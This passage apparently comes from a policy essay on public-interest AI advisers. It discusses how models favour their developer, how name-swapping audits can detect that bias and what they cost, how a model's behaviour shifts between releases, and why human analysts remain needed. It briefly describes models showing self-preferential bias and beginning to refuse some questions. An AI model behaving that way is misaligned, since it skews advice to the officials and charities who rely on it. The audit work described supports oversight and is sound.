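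Instructions might also reduce a model's bias toward its maker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company matched the identity they were assigned. When told they were Kingo, a fictional model, they preferred Ramp AI, its fictional developer. The operator of a public-interest adviser could give it a neutral identity and test whether its advice became less biased. The experiment measured how strongly models associated companies with good or bad words, so the effect on policy advice is unknown.

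Independent audits can find biases that no single conversation would reveal. An auditor could take a ministry's old questions, change only the developer's name, and compare the grades of the answers. If grades vary by about 25% of the scale from answer to answer, the auditor would need about 390 answers for each of two names to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 5% of the scale. At 2,000 tokens an answer and Fable 5.2's price, the output would cost just over \$60, which even a small watchdog could afford, although grading would cost extra.

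The watchdog would have to repeat the audit with each new version of the model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok releases and found that a model's political behaviour could change while its average stance stayed much the same. For example, a model might begin refusing some questions while answering the rest as before. Auditors also couldn't test the model by changing the developer's name when a question names no developer, such as whether ninety days of testing is too long for the whole industry. For those questions, they would need experts to judge whether the advice was balanced.

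Trained analysts can do that. They can also check a deadline with the office that set it, notice when a briefing omits an important study, and ask people about things that nobody has published. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, so people with the right knowledge can still recognise poor open-ended work. But the job test shows that a selective list of real papers could easily get past a busy reader. Analysts would be harder to mislead if they wrote down their own view and searched for evidence before consulting the model.

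Analysts are expensive, have biases of their own, and sometimes leave to work for developers. Most ministries would still do better to hire analysts before buying early access, because analysts could shorten the 40 weeks of preparation and make better use of the models already on sale. A small charity may be able to afford a good model but not an analyst, so it would gain more from a shared public-interest adviser whose operator employs analysts.
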